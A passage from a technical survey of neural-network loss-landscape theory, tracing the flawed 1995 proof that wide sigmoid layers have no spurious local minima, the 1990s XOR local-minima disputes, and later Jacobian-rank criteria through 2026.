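A wide hidden layer can get around this limit, because the hidden units' responses can be linearly independent even when the inputs are not, and the output layer is linear in those responses. Poston and colleagues in 1991 and Yu in 1992 used this to argue that about one hidden unit per training example rules out spurious local minima. Yu and Chen (1995), in *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation learning*, gave the version that later work usually cites, for N different inputs, N − 1 sigmoid hidden units and one "dummy" unit. Ding and colleagues and Sun and colleagues examine the claim in a form which says that every local minimum is global if the network has m ≥ N sigmoid units and some input coordinate takes a different value on every example.

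The argument depends on the rank of the hidden-output matrix H, whose entry in row i and column j is σ(wⱼ·xᵢ), the output of hidden unit j on example i. The predictions on the training set are Hv. The output-weight equation makes the residual vector orthogonal to every column of H. If H has rank N, its columns span all N dimensions, so the residual must be zero. Any critical point where H has rank N, including any local minimum, therefore fits the training set exactly and has zero loss. This part of the argument is sound and does not use the hidden-weight equation.

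Another sound step shows that H has rank N for almost all hidden weights. With m = N, H has rank N exactly when its determinant is not zero. The sigmoid is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, so the determinant is an analytic function of W. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one W for which the determinant is not zero.

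Steep sigmoid units can make the determinant of H nonzero. The N inputs have different positions along almost any direction, so we can number the examples by position. Suppose unit j switches from 0 to 1 just before example j. For three examples, the rows of H then approach (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) as the units become steeper. This triangular matrix has determinant 1, so H has a nonzero determinant when the units are steep enough. Unit 1 outputs almost 1 on every example, so a constant unit, equivalent to an output bias, can replace it. This accounts for the N − 1 sigmoid units and one dummy unit in Yu and Chen's count.

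The step depends on the activation. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, states it for every nonzero analytic activation, but linear units are analytic and their H never has rank above d. The step does hold for sigmoid units with biases, so a network with N such hidden units can exactly fit any labels on N different inputs. Training only the output weights, with the hidden weights fixed at random values, also reaches the best fit with probability one, because the loss is convex in v.

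Every spurious local minimum must therefore lie in the set where H has rank below N, which has measure zero. This does not rule out gradient descent converging to such minima. For example, the global minima of (1 − vw)² also form a set of measure zero, and gradient descent converges to them from almost every starting point. To prove the claim, one must show that every local minimum where H has rank below N has zero loss.

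### The step that fails

At a critical point (W*, v*) with positive loss, H must have rank below N. An arbitrarily small change to W* restores full rank, because the weights that give H full rank are dense. From there, gradient descent on the output weights alone lowers the loss continuously to zero. Sun and colleagues call this result "Property PT", meaning that from every point, some arbitrarily small perturbation leads to the start of a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum.

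Yu and Chen concluded that every suboptimal critical point is "unstable in the sense of Lyapunov", which means that some motions starting arbitrarily close to it move a fixed distance away. They inferred that the loss has no spurious local minima. The inference fails because the small change to W* may raise the loss slightly. The path then starts at a higher loss than the original point and may not drop below the original loss until it is far away, so the original point may still be a local minimum.

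The single unit with σ(t) = −(t − 1)²/8 illustrates this. It is trained on one example, x = 1 with label 1, so N = m = 1 and H is the number σ(w). H has full rank for every w except 1, as the argument requires. But the loss (1 − vσ(w))² has a spurious local minimum at v = w = 1, where it equals 1, as the earlier calculation showed.

Moving w from 1 to 1.1 gives σ(w) = −0.00125 and, with v still at 1, raises the loss to about 1.0025. Lowering v from there gives the strictly decreasing path of Property PT. But the loss returns to 1 only when v reaches 0, one unit from its starting value, and reaches zero only at v = −800. The path is longer when it starts closer to the minimum. For w = 1.01 it ends at v = −80,000, because fitting the label takes larger output weights the closer H is to losing rank.

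Training both weights together gives a different result. Under continuous-time gradient descent on this loss, (w − 1)²/2 − v² stays constant. Starting from v = 1 and w = 1.1, w returns to 1 while v falls only to about 0.9975, and the loss settles at 1. The decreasing path exists, but gradient descent on both weights does not follow it. The instability arises when training holds the hidden weight fixed.

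The proof for linearly independent inputs also starts with a small change to the hidden weights W, but there all the output weights are zero, so the change does not affect the loss. Any decrease after that, however small, gives a point near the original with lower loss. This reasoning does not apply when the output weights are not zero, because changing W then generally changes the loss.

Property PT still rules out strict spurious local minima. Around a strict local minimum, the loss on a small enough sphere is higher than at the centre by at least some fixed amount. Any point close enough to the centre therefore has a lower loss than every point on the sphere, so no decreasing path from it can cross the sphere. Any remaining spurious local minimum must be flat, like the one at (1, 1), which is flat in the direction of v.

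The parabola refutes the inference but not the claim, which is about sigmoid units. Sun and colleagues show that for one unit and one example with nonzero input and label, the loss has no spurious local minima if and only if the activation is never zero at one of its own local minima or maxima. The parabola is zero at its maximum, but a sigmoid has no maximum or minimum, so the loss of one sigmoid unit on one such example has no spurious local minimum. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) reported a counterexample to the claim with three hidden units and four examples in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*. Ding and colleagues later refuted the claim for every width.

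### A flawed proof repeated as fact

Hamey (1994), in *Comments on "Can backpropagation error surface not have local minima?"*, pointed out that Yu's 1992 proof was flawed and that its claims remained unproved. Yu had assumed only that the network can fit arbitrary labels on the given inputs, and replied that adding this assumption to the paper's first lemma would avoid the problem. But the assumption is not enough for a general activation, because the parabola unit meets it for its one example (v can be any number) and still has a spurious local minimum.

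Yu and Chen's paper followed a year later, and others took the result as established. *The local minima-free condition of feedforward neural networks for outer-supervised learning* (Huang, 1998) concluded that a network with at least as many hidden units as training examples necessarily converges to a global minimum with zero error. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers wrote that the original proof works only under an unusual definition of local minimum. Nguyen and Hein still stated in 2017 that Yu and Chen had shown every local minimum to be global when the hidden layer has N − 1 units, and presented their own work as a generalization to deeper networks. Sun and colleagues found the claim among the main results of an older survey of the field.

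Ding and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Li and colleagues with discovering the gap in Yu and Chen's proof. Golikov's lecture notes, dated December 2020, still contain the same faulty step. Golikov starts at a supposed local minimum with positive loss, changes the hidden weights slightly to restore full rank, and follows gradient descent on the output weights alone until the loss is zero, which happens outside a fixed neighbourhood of the starting point. Golikov correctly infers that this restricted motion is unstable, but then writes that the point "cannot be a minimum". Every step before that conclusion also holds for the parabola unit at v = w = 1, which is a local minimum.

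## The XOR problem and its disputed local minima, 1989 to 1999

The counterexample with three hidden units and four examples came out of a decade of argument about one small data set, XOR. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 therefore have the labels 0, 1, 1 and 0.

A single threshold unit can compute all 16 functions from two binary inputs to a binary output except XOR and its complement (Bland, 1998, *Learning XOR*). XOR is therefore among the smallest problems that need a hidden unit, and it became a standard test for training methods. It also narrowly fails the linear independence condition in Gori and Tesi's theorem. With a constant input for the bias, the four input vectors (1, x₁, x₂) are linearly dependent, because those for 00 and 11 have the same sum as those for 01 and 10.

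Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output (a 2-2-1 network) on XOR in 1986. According to cybertronai, about two of their hundreds of runs ended in what looked like a local minimum. Like most early XOR papers, theirs used a sigmoid for the output unit as well as the hidden units. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so many researchers changed the labels to 0.1 and 0.9, which finite weights can fit exactly.

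### Two claims of local minima

Blum (1989) claimed to prove in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks* that the 2-2-1 network has a continuous family of local minima with nonzero error. Mizutani and Dreyfus describe these points in *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning*. The hidden units' weights and biases are all zero, so both units output ½ on every example. Both output weights equal w, the output bias is L, and the network's output, σ(L + w), is halfway between the two labels. This condition fixes only the sum L + w, so the points form a line.

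In 1991 Lisboa and Perantonis published what they called a complete solution of the XOR problem, with four types of local minimum. In each type, the network outputs the average label for some of the examples and fits any others exactly. With labels 0.1 and 0.9, the output is 0.5 on all four examples, 0.5 on two examples with different labels, 0.63 on three examples, or 0.37 on three examples.

### A saddle worked out in full

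In a 2-2-1 network with a linear output and labels 0 and 1, the simplest of these points has zero input weights. Both hidden units have the same bias β and the same output weight v, and the output bias v₀ makes the output ½ for every input. The residuals are (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 and the mean squared loss is ¼.

Both critical-point equations hold. Because the hidden outputs and their slopes are the same on every example, the equations require only that the residuals be orthogonal to 1, x₁ and x₂. The residuals are orthogonal to 1 because they sum to zero. They are orthogonal to x₁ because x₁ is nonzero only on the examples 10 and 11, whose residuals −½ and ½ cancel, and to x₂ because the residuals on 01 and 11 cancel in the same way.

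Now change the input weights of one unit to (a, b) and those of the other to (−a, −b). With s = ax₁ + bx₂, the output changes by

v[σ(β + s) + σ(β − s) − 2σ(β)] ≈ vσ″(β)s².

The first-order changes of the two units cancel. On the four examples s² equals 0, b², a² and (a + b)², and its product with the residuals sums to ½[(a + b)² − a² − b²] = ab. The mean squared loss is therefore

¼ + ½vσ″(β)ab,

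up to terms of fourth order in a and b. If v and σ″(β) are not zero, one sign of ab lowers the loss and the other raises it, so the point is a saddle. For example, with v = β = 1 the sigmoid's second derivative is about −0.091. Setting a = b = ½ lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.243, while a = ½ and b = −½ raises it to 0.261.

Blum's points have β = 0, where the sigmoid has no curvature and the second-order term vanishes. But changing β slightly, and adjusting v₀ to keep the output at ½, gives the units some curvature without changing the loss. A further small step then lowers the loss, so these points are saddles too. The same argument works when v = 0. It also works with a sigmoid output unit, because the unit's slope is the same on all four examples. Mizutani and Dreyfus calculate that for labels between 0 and 1 the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue on Blum's line, so refuting the claim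 required higher derivatives.

The argument needs two hidden units. With only one, nothing cancels the first-order change in the output, and this change adds a positive term proportional to a² + b² to the loss. For a sigmoid unit with β = 0 and v ≠ 0, this term dominates, so the point is a local minimum. The minimum is spurious because a steep unit that separates one example from the other three brings the mean squared loss close to 1/6.

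When all the weights of the 2-2-1 network except the output bias are close to zero, the loss falls only at fourth order, so gradient descent moves very slowly. This may explain a 1991 experiment by Hirose and colleagues, which Bland describes, where training failed in every run that started with weights within ±0.05 and in none that started within ±0.5. Hirose's group concluded that there was a local minimum around zero. Bland could not reproduce an effect this strong, and found a descending path to a solution from each of about 20,000 settings with small weights.

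Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights turns the saddle into a local minimum if the penalty excludes the output bias. The penalty is second-order in the weights, so near zero it outweighs the fourth-order descent, however small its coefficient. Counts of minima in penalised XOR networks, such as those in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), therefore do not contradict results on the plain squared loss.

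### One hidden unit with direct connections

XOR needs only one hidden unit if the inputs also connect directly to the output. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, analysed this network, which has seven weights, with labels 0.1 and 0.9. To fit them, the weighted sum that enters the output unit must be −2.197 for the label 0.1 and 2.197 for the label 0.9. Adding the sums for 00 and 11 and subtracting those for 01 and 10 cancels the output bias and the direct connections. What remains is

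v(h₀₀ − h₀₁ − h₁₀ + h₁₁) = −8.789,

where h is the hidden unit's output on each example. Unless the bracket is zero, this determines v, and the other three output-side weights follow. With hidden bias w₀ and input weights w₁ and w₂, the bracket is zero only when w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 or w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ = 0. The exact fits therefore form a three-dimensional region, with one fit for almost every choice of the three hidden weights.

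Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that all other critical points are saddles, with losses of 0.32, about 0.403 and about 0.407. They concluded that training ends in a saddle with probability zero because the saddles form regions of at most two dimensions, which have zero volume in weight space. Zero volume alone does not prove this, since the exact fits also have zero volume.

They also started training exactly at the saddle where all weights are zero. Gradient descent on the total loss stayed there because the total gradient is zero. When they updated the weights after each example instead, training escaped the saddle and reached almost zero error, because the gradients of the individual examples are not zero there and cancel only in the sum.

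### Two hidden units

The 2-2-1 network without direct connections was harder to settle. A short argument rules out three of Lisboa and Perantonis's four types at finite weights. Let ρᵢ be the residual on example i times the slope of the output unit there. At a critical point, the gradient with respect to the weights into each hidden unit j is zero. If unit j has a nonzero output weight, the four input vectors (1, x₁, x₂), weighted by ρᵢσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ), must therefore sum to zero. The only linear relation among these vectors has coefficients proportional to (1, −1, −1, 1), so the four values of ρᵢσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) have the same absolute value. Since the slopes are positive, the network fits either all four examples exactly or none of them. If both output weights are zero, the output is constant, which is the type with output 0.5 everywhere.

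The first of the five examples that Lisboa and Perantonis gave, in Bland's transcription and rounded to two decimals, has the hidden units

h₁ = σ(−5.52x₁ − 13.69x₂ + 1.14) and h₂ = σ(−4.51x₁ + 12.28x₂ + 4.74)

and the output σ(−2.78h₁ − 5.06h₂ + 5.06). The outputs on the four examples are about 0.11, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.50. On 01 and 11, the weighted sum is −12.5 and −18.1 for the first hidden unit, and 17.0 and 12.5 for the second. Both units are saturated on these examples, meaning that their outputs are almost exactly 0 or 1 and barely respond to the weights. The network therefore gives the same output on both examples, although their labels differ, and the slopes that could separate them are below 0.000004.

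Bland continued gradient descent from these weights for 10,000 steps, and the squared error, measured against the labels 0 and 1, stayed just above 0.5. A numerical search then found descending paths to two different solutions, as well as paths to solutions from the other four examples. In a wider test, gradient descent failed to solve XOR from about 85% of 2,744 starting points, but a descending path to a solution existed from every point where it stopped.

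In *XOR has no local minima*, Hamey (1998) proved that the 2-2-1 network's loss has no local minima by analyzing trajectories along which training could escape from each supposed minimum. A year later, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that the same loss has several regions of local minima, in which one or both hidden units are saturated on at least two examples.

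The two results are compatible because complete saturation requires infinite weights. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers also proved that every finite point has a path to zero error along which the error strictly decreases. They used this to explain why experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima", because rounding can make a nearly flat slope look completely flat. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) likewise wrote in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that the points reported in 1991 correspond to local minima with infinite weights, and that there are none at finite weights.

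### Three hidden units and minima at infinity

An XOR network with three hidden units has N − 1 hidden units for N = 4 examples, the number that Yu and Chen claimed was enough. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found a region of local minima with nonzero error in this 2-3-1 network as well. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, point out that this region also lies at infinite weights. Using similar ideas, they prove that sigmoid networks with linear outputs and at least two units in each hidden layer have local minima at infinity for almost every data set.

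For XOR and a linear output, their calculation is short. Let unit j have input weights (aⱼ, bⱼ), bias Bⱼ and output weight vⱼ, with no output bias. If all the biases go to infinity, every hidden output tends to 1. If the output weights sum to ½, the network's output tends to ½ on every example and the mean squared loss to ¼. At large finite biases, each hidden output falls short of 1 by about e^(−Bⱼ − aⱼx₁ − bⱼx₂). Multiplying these shortfalls by the residuals (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 gives the loss

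¼ − ¼ Σⱼ vⱼ e^(−Bⱼ)(1 − e^(−aⱼ))(1 − e^(−bⱼ)),

plus terms that are either positive or much smaller. Now suppose that every vⱼ is positive and that aⱼ and bⱼ always have opposite signs. Each term of the sum is then negative, so the loss is above ¼ at all nearby finite weights. The limit is a local minimum at infinity, and the calculation works for any number of hidden units.

A path along which the loss never rises leads out of this minimum. For example, three units with output weights 1/6, input weights (1, −1) and biases 5 give a loss of 0.2509. If the first input weight of every unit decreases from 1 to −1, the loss falls steadily to 0.2479, which is below the limiting value of ¼. In the limit, the same change keeps the loss at ¼ and leads from the local minima to points that have other points of lower loss arbitrarily close to them.

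Whether such a region counts as a local minimum depends on the definition. Under the usual one, its points qualify if infinite weights are allowed. Poston and colleagues, who argued in 1991 that wide hidden layers are sufficient, instead considered whether a barrier of positive height separates a point from a better one. There is no such barrier here. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers called a region of local minima "non-attracting" if, from points arbitrarily close to it, there are paths along which the loss strictly decreases to a value below that of the region. Petzka and Sminchisescu relax this definition to allow paths along which the loss stays level in places but never rises.

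Petzka and Sminchisescu illustrate such regions with the function x²(1 − y²). Every point with x = 0 and −1 < y < 1 is a local minimum with value 0. Moving along x = 0 to y = 2 keeps the value at 0, and from there any change in x lowers it. Bland's numerical test would classify these minima as escapable, because it accepted steps that left the error unchanged and treated any path to a solution as proof that the starting point was not a local minimum. The test therefore cannot rule out flat local minima in general, but the result for the 2-2-1 network still holds because it rests on Hamey's proof and the strictly decreasing paths.

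The 2-3-1 result therefore refutes the claim about N − 1 units only if local minima at infinity count. It does not give finite weights at which a wide sigmoid network has a spurious local minimum.

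## Exact learning and the rank of the Jacobian, 2016 to 2018

In the early 1990s, Gori and Tesi's proof for linearly independent inputs relied mainly on the critical-point equation for the hidden weights, and Yu and Chen's proof for wide layers used only the one for the output weights. Shen combined the two equations in a 2016 analysis, presented at a computer vision conference in 2018. Even the XOR inputs are linearly dependent, so Shen assumed exact learning instead of linear independence and looked for network properties that would make every local minimum an exact fit.

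### One linear system for all critical points

Shen first requires the error function, which compares an output with its label, to be differentiable in the output and to have zero gradient only at a global minimum. The squared error and the Cauchy error δ² log(1 + a²/δ²), where a is the residual, both meet these conditions. The Cauchy error is not convex, but its slope is zero only at a = 0. With either error, the gradient with respect to the output is zero on an example exactly when the network fits that example.

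Let e be the vector of these gradients for all N examples and K outputs. For the squared loss, e is the residual vector r. The critical-point equations then become one linear system,

P e = 0,

where P has a row for every weight and a column for every pair of an example and an output. P is the transpose of the Jacobian J. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, column i of P contains the m hidden outputs σ(wⱼ·xᵢ) and the md products vⱼσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢₖ. Both P and e depend on all the weights, so the system is linear only in appearance.

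In Shen's Theorem 1, every local minimum is global if exact learning holds and, at every setting of the weights, P is nonzero and e lies in the span of the rows of P. The span condition means that e = Pᵀa for some vector a with one entry per weight. At a critical point Pe = 0, so ‖e‖² = aᵀPe = 0 and the network fits every example.

The first condition is redundant, because if P is zero, the second forces e to be zero too. The second is hard to use because it restates the conclusion at critical points, where e is orthogonal to every row of P and so can lie in their span only if it is zero. Shen considered the second condition "hardly possible to be realised" by design and proposed a stronger condition on P alone. Proposition 1 requires P to have rank NK, the number of examples times the number of outputs, at every setting of the weights.

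The useful part of this proposition applies to one point at a time. For the squared loss and one output, Jᵀr = 0 at a critical point, so if J has rank N there, r must be zero. The critical point is then an exact fit, so the argument does not need to assume exact learning.

P can have rank NK only if it has at least NK rows, so Shen recommends at least NK weights. With one hidden layer and one output, that means m(d + 1) ≥ N. For 1,000 examples with ten inputs, 91 hidden units satisfy this, with 1,001 weights. Yu and Chen needed about 1,000 units because they used only the hidden-output matrix H, which contributes m of the Jacobian's m(d + 1) columns. Counting the hidden weights as well reduces the necessary width by a factor of about d + 1.

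### Why the rank condition fails at some weights

Having enough weights does not guarantee that the Jacobian has full rank everywhere. If all the hidden input weights in a network with one output are zero, each hidden unit has the same output and the same slope on every example. The Jacobian's output-weight columns are then all multiples of the all-ones vector, and its column for the k-th input weight of any unit is a multiple of the k-th input coordinate. These columns span at most d + 1 dimensions, however many units there are, so Proposition 1 cannot apply at such points once N exceeds d + 1.

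Setting the output weights to zero as well makes the hidden-weight columns zero, so the rank is at most one and the rank condition fails for any two examples. The weaker condition in Theorem 1 also fails when the labels are not all equal. The network outputs 0 everywhere, so r is minus the label vector, which in that case is not a multiple of the all-ones vector.

A different architecture of this kind would not help, because the theorem's conditions make every critical point an exact fit, which rules out saddles as well as spurious minima. But a network with one hidden layer and an output bias always has a critical point where W = 0, v = 0 and the bias equals the average label. The residuals sum to zero there, which satisfies the output-weight equations, and v = 0 satisfies the hidden-weight equations. Unless all the labels are equal, this point does not fit the data. For sigmoid units with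 biases and distinct inputs, it is a saddle, since small changes to one unit's input and output weights can lower the loss.

Shen tried to keep P at a high rank by choosing activations whose slope is never zero and by requiring every weight matrix to have full rank. Proposition 5 applies this approach to one hidden layer with N units. It also assumes that, for every choice of hidden weights, the hidden outputs of the N examples form a basis. H is then always invertible, so the output-weight equation alone implies an exact fit. Yu and Chen made the same claim but omitted this assumption.

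A full-rank weight matrix does not guarantee that H is invertible. If N > d, the N × d matrix W has full rank whenever d of the units have linearly independent input weights, even if the other units are copies of those. Two identical units give H two identical columns, so H is not invertible.

Copied hidden units also limit the rank of the full Jacobian J. A copy has the same input weights as the original unit, so its Jacobian columns match the original's up to scale. A network with d inputs and only d distinct input-weight vectors therefore has a Jacobian of rank at most d(d + 1). With ten inputs and 1,000 hidden units, W can have full rank while J has rank at most 110. Proposition 1 then does not apply to 111 examples, even though the network has 11,000 weights.

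Restricting training to full-rank matrices would also change the problem. Shen notes that the restriction creates no new local minima but leaves open whether it can exclude every global minimum. The original loss could still have spurious minima at weights of lower rank.

### XOR and other cases where the criterion is silent

Proposition 6 gives lower bounds on the rank of P for one hidden layer with biases and K ≤ m ≤ N. With one output, the larger of its two bounds is always m. The proof assumes that the hidden outputs have rank m, which is false when two units are identical. For XOR, the bound is two for the network with two hidden units and three for the network with three, both below N = 4. Shen concluded that spurious local minima can exist in the two-unit network and do exist in the three-unit network, which agrees with the 1999 results.

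The actual rank is 3 or 4 at any width if some hidden unit has a nonzero output weight. The Jacobian columns for that unit's hidden weights are the vectors 1, x₁ and x₂, with each example's entry multiplied by a nonzero slope, and these three columns are linearly independent. If all the output weights are zero, the rank can be as low as 1.

At the XOR saddle from the previous section, where the input weights are zero and the output weights are not, the Jacobian has rank 3. Its columns span 1, x₁ and x₂, and the one missing direction is (1, −1, −1, 1), the direction of the residuals. Adding hidden units of the same kind does not add this direction to the span.

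A critical point can have nonzero residuals where the Jacobian has low rank, but such a point need not be a local minimum. A sigmoid output unit multiplies each example's derivatives by a positive slope, which leaves the rank unchanged, so the rank criterion also fails for the 2-2-1 network with a sigmoid output. That network still has no spurious local minima at finite weights.

Shen's condition is sufficient but far from necessary, as networks with linear units show. With one output, every column of such a network's Jacobian is a linear combination of the d input coordinates, so the Jacobian's rank is at most d. When N > d, the condition therefore fails at every setting of the weights, even though the loss has no spurious local minima.

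### Flat directions at an exact fit

The Jacobian also determines the curvature of the loss at an exact fit. The Hessian of the squared loss ½‖r‖² is

JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ),

where ∇²f(xᵢ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction on example i. At an exact fit all the residuals are zero and only JᵀJ remains. Its rank is at most N, or NK with several outputs. A network with m(d + 1) weights and one output therefore has at least m(d + 1) − N directions of zero curvature at every exact fit. For (1 − vw)², with two weights and one example, this gives the one flat direction along the hyperbola.

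Shen inferred that gradient descent would probably converge slowly in such networks. That does not follow from the flat directions. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. Since the gradient is Jᵀr,

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ μ‖r‖² = 2μL.

While μ stays above a fixed positive number, gradient descent with small enough steps reduces the loss by at least a constant factor per step, however many flat directions there are. Training is slow when μ is small. If J has rank N at the fit, the flat directions run along a surface of other exact fits, so moving along them can't reduce the loss.

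Shen also replaced the full Hessian at every step of Newton's method with the first term of its formula, JᵀJ for the squared loss, and showed that this gives the generalized Gauss–Newton method. The two matrices nearly agree near an exact fit, and Shen claims that the method then converges quadratically, as Newton's method does.

To test the method, Shen drew 20 random points from a square divided into four interlocking regions and trained a 2-20-1 network to output the number of each point's region. The activation was the bent identity, t + (√(t² + 1) − 1)/2. The network has 81 weights, including biases, so the Hessian has at least 61 zero eigenvalues at an exact fit. The method still converged quadratically to an exact fit.

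Shen then compared five activations over 100 runs from random starts. The softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), and the bent identity performed very well, while many sigmoid and tanh runs ended at what Shen called numerically spurious local minima. The softsign, t/(1 + |t|), is bounded like the sigmoid and tanh but did not have this problem, and Shen could not explain why.

All five activations have nonzero slopes everywhere, so Shen's principle does not distinguish between them. The size of the slopes may matter more. At t = 20 the sigmoid's slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the softsign's is about 0.002. Sigmoid units can therefore saturate, as they did in the XOR experiments, and leave J numerically rank-deficient even where its exact rank is N. Shen did not test this explanation.

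### Restricting the claim to some critical points

Nguyen and Hein made a claim about only some critical points, so they did not need a condition to hold for all W. For one hidden layer, they start from the sound part of Yu and Chen's argument, that a critical point is a global minimum if H, together with a column of ones for the output bias, has rank N. Their main theorem replaces this rank condition with one on curvature. For a network with at least N − 1 hidden units and an activation such as the sigmoid, tanh or softplus, a critical point is a global minimum if the Hessian with respect to the output weights and bias alone is invertible.

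The proof addresses the step that failed in 1995. If that block of the Hessian is invertible, the implicit function theorem implies that for any hidden weights close enough to the original ones, the output-layer equations have a solution close to the original output weights. Almost all of these nearby hidden weights give H full rank, and the solution then fits the data exactly. Exact fits therefore exist arbitrarily close to the critical point, so by continuity its loss is zero.

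The theorem does not apply at the spurious minimum of the parabola unit, where the second derivative with respect to v is σ(1)² = 0.

With one hidden layer, however, the condition can hold at only one width. For the squared loss, the Hessian block is a constant multiple of AᵀA, where A is H with the column of ones. The block has m + 1 rows and columns and a rank of at most N, so it can be invertible only if m + 1 ≤ N. Since the theorem assumes m ≥ N − 1, the width must be exactly N − 1. A is then square and invertible, and the direct rank argument already proves the result.

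Shen similarly objected that nondegenerate global minima, those with an invertible Hessian, can hardly exist in such large networks. Nguyen and Hein had suggested that degenerate critical points might be rare, citing a theorem that adding almost any linear function to a smooth function makes all its critical points nondegenerate. But the training loss is not a typical smooth function, because its Hessian is singular at every exact fit when the weights outnumber the examples. Adding a linear term generally tilts the flat surfaces on which the exact fits lie.

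A corollary of their theorem shows that every nondegenerate local minimum of a wide network is global, which here means an exact fit. Exact fits are degenerate in these networks, so with N − 1 or more hidden units every local minimum, including any spurious one, has a singular Hessian.

Nguyen and Hein defended their width assumption by pointing to networks with one very wide layer. One had 10,000 hidden units and was trained on 50,000 examples, and another had 400,000 units in one layer and was trained on 1.1 million examples. Both layers are well short of the assumed N − 1 units, but Nguyen and Hein conjectured that almost all local minima are still global at such widths.

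### What every critical point guarantees

Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2019), in *Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model*, dropped the rank condition and compared each critical point with a linear model built from the network's derivatives. The model's possible predictions are the sums Σₖ αₖ ∂f/∂θₖ with any coefficients αₖ, where the θₖ are the weights and the derivatives are evaluated at the critical point. Their first theorem is that the network's loss at any differentiable critical point equals the lowest loss of this model.

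The proof is short for one hidden layer and the squared loss. The derivative of f with respect to vⱼ is σ(wⱼ·x), so f = Σⱼ vⱼ ∂f/∂vⱼ, and the network's predictions are a linear combination of the columns of J. At a critical point, the residuals are orthogonal to those columns. The predictions are therefore the orthogonal projection of the labels onto the column space of J, and no other combination of the columns is closer to the labels.

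Shen's criterion is the special case where J has rank N, so its columns span the whole space of label vectors and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the loss comes entirely from the part of the labels outside the columns' span. At the XOR saddle, the columns span the same space as 1, x₁ and x₂, so the network does as well as linear regression on the inputs. The best linear fit to XOR is ½ everywhere, with a mean squared loss of ¼.

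For local minima, Kawaguchi and colleagues strengthen the result by enlarging the linear model. Suppose a small enough change to the weights at a local minimum leaves all the predictions unchanged. The new point has the same loss and is also a local minimum, so its gradient is zero, but its Jacobian may have different columns. The residuals are unchanged, so they must be orthogonal to these columns too. The loss is therefore as low as that of the best linear model using the derivatives from all such nearby points.

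This implies that a network of any width with sigmoid units, biases and distinct inputs has no zero output weights at a spurious local minimum. Suppose a local minimum has a hidden unit whose output weight is zero. Its input weights can change without affecting the predictions, so Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ) = 0 for all w in a small ball. The sum is analytic in w, so it is zero for every w. Since some choice of N such units makes H invertible, r must be zero, and the minimum is global.

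Kawaguchi and colleagues interpret their theorems as putting nonconvex training on the same theoretical footing as convex training with hand-chosen features, unless one has a reason to prefer those features. But hand-chosen features are fixed before training, while the features in the theorem depend on where training ends and can be useless there. At v = w = 1, both derivatives of the parabola unit's output are zero, so the induced model can predict only 0. The network and this model both have a loss of 1, so the theorem holds, even though other weights fit the label exactly.

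The old "for all W" problem recurs in their treatment of wide networks. They write that every critical point of a sufficiently over-parameterised network is a global minimum, but they argue for this by choosing particular hidden weights. For inputs of length one, they give each example its own ReLU unit, active only on that example, so that H contains an invertible diagonal matrix. The argument covers only critical points with those hidden weights, or with others that give full rank.

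### Rank conditions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use rank to locate possible spurious minima. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) does this for polynomial activations. With σ(t) = t², the network computes the quadratic form xᵀSx, where S = Σⱼ vⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ is symmetric and d × d. If S is invertible, d of the units have linearly independent input weights and nonzero output weights, and small changes to those input weights can move S in every symmetric direction. A critical point of the loss is then also a critical point with respect to S, and because the squared loss is convex in S, it is a global minimum.

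Every spurious local minimum therefore has a singular S. This argument works if the derivatives span all the quadratic forms the network could compute, even if the Jacobian has rank below N, and the result holds whether or not an exact fit exists. For two inputs and the activation tᵏ, *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* gives a sharper result, that the function at any spurious local minimum can be computed with at most k/2 units, rounded down. For cubic units, one is enough.

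Dus (2026) again uses a condition on all weights in *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks*. Variable projection trains only the hidden weights, setting the output weights to their least-squares optimum for the current hidden weights. Dus assumes that the hidden outputs and their derivatives together span all N dimensions and concludes that every local minimum of the resulting loss is global. For random inputs, the assumption holds with probability one at any given weights if there are enough of these functions and they are linearly independent. Two identical hidden units violate that independence. The probability-one result also applies to only one setting of the weights at a time, so it does not establish the assumption at every setting for the same data.

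Dus treats drops in the rank of H separately, because the new loss can jump where the rank changes. With the parabola unit, for every w other than 1, the best v fits the label and the loss is 0, but at w = 1 the unit outputs 0 whatever v is, and the loss is 1. Variable projection thus turns the spurious minimum into an isolated high point, but the loss becomes discontinuous and the output weight diverges near w = 1. Dus smooths the jump by adding a small multiple of the identity to HᵀH before inverting it.

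Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, states the rank criterion with an exception for a set of weights of measure zero. For almost all inputs, every critical point outside this set fits the training data exactly. The result covers many networks with analytic activations, including transformers, provided that one layer has more weights than the number of examples times the number of outputs and meets a condition on its derivatives.

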